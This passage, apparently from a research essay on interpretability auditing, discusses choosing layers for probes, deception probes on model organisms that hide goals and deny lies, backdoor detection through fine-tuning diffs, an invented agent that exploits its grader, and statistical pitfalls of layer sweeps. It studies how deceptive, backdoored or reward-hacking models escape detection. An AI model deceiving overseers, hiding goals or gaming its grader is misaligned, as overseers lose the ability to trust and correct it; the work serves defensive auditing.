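| A cat-and-car neuron turns out to detect a V shape | Tools | The network itself never changed |
| The best layer for reading an emotion differs from the best layer for editing it | Tools, perhaps with architecture | Both measurements used the same model |

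Data explain the first two rows well, and both concern whether a clean or readable representation forms. Architecture or task better explains most of the rows about depth. This division is suggestive but partly reflects which experiments people have run. Hardly anyone has kept the architecture and task fixed while changing the level of abstraction at which the data vary, so the claim that this level decides the layer has rarely been tested.

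The effect of the data can also depend on the network's design. In the image classifiers with tunnels, adding classes delayed the tunnel much more in ResNet-34 than in VGG-19, at least at one accuracy threshold. Researchers who vary only the data in one network could therefore find a large shift or almost none, depending on the network they choose.

The test suggested for CoinRun, which keeps the amount of variation the same and changes its level, would therefore be more informative if researchers ran it on two architectures. If changing the dataset moved the concepts in the predicted direction in both, the location claim would have its first solid support. If the concepts moved in only one, that would mean the data can move a concept only where the architecture allows it.

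## Which layers should an auditor of a model examine?

Auditors have to choose layers now, before anyone has properly tested whether training data decide where concepts form. The safest course is to examine several layers spread across the network and check the choice on fresh data. Auditors can also use the diversity hypothesis, mainly to predict which concepts they may fail to find in any layer.

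Auditors increasingly need to examine a model's activations because its written output is becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in its text. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

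### One layer, a sweep or several together

Many auditing methods rely on probes. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find where in a network information is readable, and later turned them into safety monitors. A monitor can use any layer where the probe works, but claiming that a concept sits in a particular layer also requires evidence that probes do worse on other layers.

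The simplest approach is to examine a single layer, often near the middle of the network. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried layers 20, 25 and 31 of a language model in preliminary experiments, then used layer 20 for its main analysis of ten deception datasets.

Other researchers test every layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored a probe at each of a model's 32 layers and chose the layer with the highest score, taking the earliest if there was a tie.

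A third approach combines layers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, read six evenly spaced layers from 30% to 90% of a model's depth. One of their detectors trains a linear probe on each layer and averages the probes that fit the training data well enough. Another is a small transformer that takes in all six layers and learns how to weight them.

Combining layers can help a lot. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts whether a language model is about to produce harmful text. On Llama-3.1-8B, its combined signals reached an average F1 score of 73.1 out of 100, compared with 59.9 for the single layer the researchers had picked as best. A probe on the last layer scored slightly higher than that layer, at 60.9, presumably because the researchers had made their choice using other data. ForeSight also selects which activations to use within each layer, so the number of layers may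 not explain the whole gain.

### Deception probes at different depths

The choice of layer matters most if early layers are among the candidates. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six language models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes to tell the deceptive arguments from the honest ones. In early layers, accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. It peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was above 90% in the best model, about 40 percentage points higher than in its worst layers. In the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. The study covers only one kind of deception, so it doesn't show whether the same layer would be best for another.

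Differences among later layers can be tiny. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested truth probes in nine models at half depth, three-quarters depth and the final layer. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Of twelve comparisons with the final layer, only one showed a clear difference, a gain of 0.024 at half depth. If depth made no difference, twelve independent comparisons at the usual 95% level would still produce at least one such result 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Depth made no measurable difference when the probes were applied to new kinds of data.

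Lies about hidden goals are harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can test ways of finding it. One acts on a belief that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. For each probe, the team chose the single layer that gave the best results on a different kind of lie, in which a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie.

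The probes did much worse on the trained lies. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe design from earlier work and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the team's own design, which reads the activations at the model's answer to the question "did you lie?"

A badly chosen layer could explain part of this drop, but there are other possible causes. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 and from 0.87 to 0.75, which suggests that the cut-off between "lie" and "honest" was also in the wrong place. The older probe did poorly even when a prompt rather than training made the model hide what it believed about the user's gender, so the type of lie matters as well. Cooney and colleagues suggest trying probes that read several layers.

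Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a small transformer to read six layers together, using many of the same model organisms and a much larger and more varied training set. On eight models that deny a hidden goal, it reached a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.75 for each of Cooney and colleagues' probes. The extra layers may not explain the improvement, because the training data and the probe's design also changed. A much simpler method did as well, with a median of 0.913. It compares the probabilities each model gives to admitting and to denying the lie when asked whether it had answered truthfully.

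An auditor's results also depend on the situation in which they question the model. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies it. Their probe detected the denials almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.997) when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but its AUROC was only 0.75 when the prompt described a user on the free tier, with whom the model behaves normally. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. If so, the model would not be lying there, and an auditor could not detect a lie at any layer.

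A good layer for one dataset is sometimes good for another. *TRACE* (2026) used one dataset to choose a layer for detecting harmful responses and a second only to check the choice. When the researchers repeated the probing on two models, the chosen layers came within 0.25 percentage points of the best average. But *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that a high score on the training data was not enough to identify a layer that generalises, and that the right layer differed from model to model. An auditor can therefore start with a layer from another study, but should check it on the model and kind of data being audited.

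### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors don't have to choose a layer in advance if they can compare the model with the version it came from. Fine-tuning usually keeps the architecture, so each neuron has a counterpart in the original. In the simplest version of this idea, the auditor computes how much each neuron's weights have changed,

d_i = ‖w_i′ − w_i‖ / ‖w_i‖,

where w_i and w_i′ are neuron i's weights before and after fine-tuning, and ranks the neurons of all layers in one list. The layers that deserve attention are then a result of the comparison.

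Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare models neuron by neuron to find behaviours that training has put in. They tested the approach on models with three kinds of flaw:

- backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
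- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't mention it

They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This reuse should make the changes easier to interpret, because a description of a neuron in the original model remains a useful guide to its role in the fine-tuned one. The same researchers had found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which also helps.

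*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares whole layers instead. It brings several existing methods into one procedure for finding backdoors when the auditor doesn't know the trigger:

1. Compute the difference between the suspect model and the original, either in their weights or in their activations on ordinary text.
2. Extract a few directions from this difference at every layer.
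3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words, for instance with the J-lens.

An auditor who finds a list full of words about bank transfers, for example, has a lead to investigate. The paper also tests backdoors designed to evade particular methods. Its score is meant only for comparing the methods and is not ready to use as a detector.

Comparing a model with an earlier version only works if the earlier version lacks the unwanted behaviour, so it would miss anything the model had already learned in pretraining. It also leaves many candidates to check, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feedforward layers and some will change a lot for harmless reasons. The layers that changed most may not be the ones that hold the concept, because fine-tuning could alter how a late layer uses a concept that an early layer already computed.

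### From training records to predictions

The methods described so far don't use information about the training data. If the diversity hypothesis is right, an auditor with access to training records could list the properties that varied and the level of abstraction at which each did, predict which ones should have readable features and in which layers, and then test those predictions on the model. Writing the predictions down first is important, because almost any result can look like a match afterwards.

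Take an invented agent. A company trains it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 tasks, such as repairing software, filling in spreadsheets and answering customers' emails. A single program grades every task. It runs one fixed set of checks on the files that the agent leaves behind, and gives a reward if they pass. The auditor wants to know whether the agent aims to do the tasks or merely to satisfy the grader, and starts with this list:

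| Property | Variation in training | Clean feature, if the existence claim holds | Place, if the location claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | Thousands of phrasings | Yes | Earlier layers |
| Type of file | A dozen formats | Probably | Between the two |
| Subject of the task | 40,000 tasks | Yes | Later layers |
| Rules of the grader | **One set** | **No** | None |

The last column gives an order but no layer numbers, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how to convert levels of abstraction into layers. Earlier experiments give little reason to trust even the order. For example, random textures changed late layers of image networks more than early ones. The column on clean features has better evidence behind it and contains the important warning.

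### A clean audit that means little

Doing the task and passing the checks earned the same reward throughout training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun, so the agent may have learned to pass the checks by any means. If so, it didn't need a general concept of a grader, because habits that happened to suit this one grader would have worked just as well. Agents trained on few CoinRun levels similarly relied on patches of background.

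The auditor finds clean features for software errors, spreadsheets and complaints, and none for the grader. This seems reassuring, but the hypothesis predicts the same result for an agent that exploits the grader. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that it does. Suppose also that no readable grader feature turns up in 90% of agents that exploit an unvarying grader, and in 95% of those that don't. Bayes' rule gives

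P(exploits | no feature) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

The clean audit has barely reduced the suspicion, because a clean result is weak evidence when the auditor would probably have missed the problem anyway. If the company had used many different graders, and this had left only 20% of exploiting agents without a readable feature, the same finding would have reduced the suspicion to 5%.

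Real agents may be easier to audit than the one in this example. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior and describes probes that detect it. This may be because language models are exposed to many varied texts about exams, tests and cheating in pretraining, before they are trained against any particular grader. Similarly, varied biographies of some invented people made facts about others readable. The example applies better to agents trained from scratch and to grader quirks that no text describes.

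The auditor can also use the list to address a blind spot, by replacing the grader with one that has different rules, telling the agent about the change and comparing its behaviour and activations under the two graders. An agent that cares about the task should carry on as before. The company could also vary the grader during training. In CoinRun, a little variation in the coin's position made a large difference, although nobody has shown that the same holds for graders.

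### The luck of the best layer

Probing every layer takes little computing, because one run of the model yields the activations of all of them and linear probes are quick to train. But the highest score among the layers reflects chance as well as how good that layer is.

Suppose that a model has 80 layers and that none of them contains any information about deception. The auditor tests a probe at each layer on 200 examples, half of them deceptive. Each probe's true accuracy is 50%, but the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of

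√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

On average, the highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best probe would therefore score about 50 + 2.43 × 3.5 ≈ 58.5%, even though it detects nothing.

However, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, because most of what the residual stream holds at one layer is still there at the next. A sweep of 80 layers might therefore behave like a sweep of 20 independent ones, or even five. The table shows the average gain from luck, in percentage points.

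| Independent layers | 200 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 5,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 80 | **8.6** | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The gain is usually smaller when some layers do contain the information, because only layers with nearly the best accuracy are likely to score highest. But luck can still decide which of them does. If the true accuracies of two layers are 86% and 85%, and their errors on 200 examples are independent, the worse layer scores higher almost 40% of the time. If someone retrains a model on different data and the peak moves from layer 41 to layer 42, the shift may be only noise.

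Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for picking the best of many layers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, computes an interval for the probe at every layer but warns that, for this reason, the intervals can't independently confirm the choice of layer.

The remedy is to train the probes on one set of examples, pick the layer on a second, and measure the chosen probe once on a third. If examples are scarce, cross-validation can replace the second set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* divided the training examples into five parts, trained on four and scored each layer on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was used for scoring. Its test sets played no role in choosing the layer. PRISM also kept its final test data out of the choice.

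Choosing between probes requires the same care. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets to find the probe with the best average. It also reported the best result from any probe on each dataset, which it calls an "oracle" evaluation. This shows what a perfect choice of probe could achieve, but an auditor can't make that choice without already knowing which responses are deceptive.

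A separate set protects against choosing a layer that scored well by chance, but not against a change in the kind of data. If the training, selection and test sets all contain lies that a prompt requested, the procedure will pick a layer that works for requested lies. It is better to take the three sets from three different sources.

Auditors who have no unused data left can still estimate how high the best score would be by chance. They randomly shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest", repeat the whole sweep and record the best score, then do this several hundred times. If shuffled labels often produce a best score of 59%, the original 59% is not evidence that any layer holds the concept. This check also accounts for the similarity between layers, because the shuffled sweeps use the same activations.

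### Features that stay hard to read

Even a careful audit might cover only the features that people can interpret. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues used the term "non-diverse features" for the hard-to-interpret features that arise when training data lacks diversity, and asked whether these features remain when the data is diverse. If they do, a model trained on varied data contains both interpretable features and others that current methods miss, and the missed features could matter more in more capable models. Hilton and colleagues also asked whether even datasets as broad as ImageNet lack diversity at some levels of abstraction.

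Their own network gave some reason for concern, because it still avoided many buzzsaws after they removed its buzzsaw feature. Boxo and colleagues saw something comparable in language models. They deleted the direction that their deception probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

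Those extra directions are not necessarily non-diverse features. Some may reflect things that accompany deceptive arguments, such as a more insistent style, and others may be readable once someone looks at them. But the result shows that an auditor who finds one clean deception feature may not have found everything the model represents about deception.

Unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, poses a similar risk. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who judged such a model by its answers would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

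An auditor can estimate how much of the mechanism they have missed by deleting every feature they found for a concept and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws. An audit could report this figure for each concept it covers. A high figure would show that the readable features are only part of the mechanism, even if each one is clean.

### If the location claim is false

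Most of this advice doesn't depend on the location claim. Reading layers at several depths is sensible whether data, architecture or task decides where a concept sits. The reason to separate selection from testing is statistical, and comparing the model with an earlier version shows which layers changed. An auditor who wants to delete or steer a concept should also test edits at several layers, since the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing it.

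An auditor who uses the list of things that never varied in training to predict which features will be missing is relying on the existence claim. Swapping the grader doesn't rely on that claim, because it tests the agent's behavior as well as what its activations contain.

On present evidence, an auditor should not examine only the layers that the location claim predicts. The benefit would be small. With 200 test examples, narrowing the search from 80 independent layers to five would reduce the gain due to luck from 8.6 points to 4.1, but the auditor could achieve the same reduction by keeping all 80 layers and collecting about 870 test examples. If the prediction were wrong, the narrower search could miss the concept altogether.
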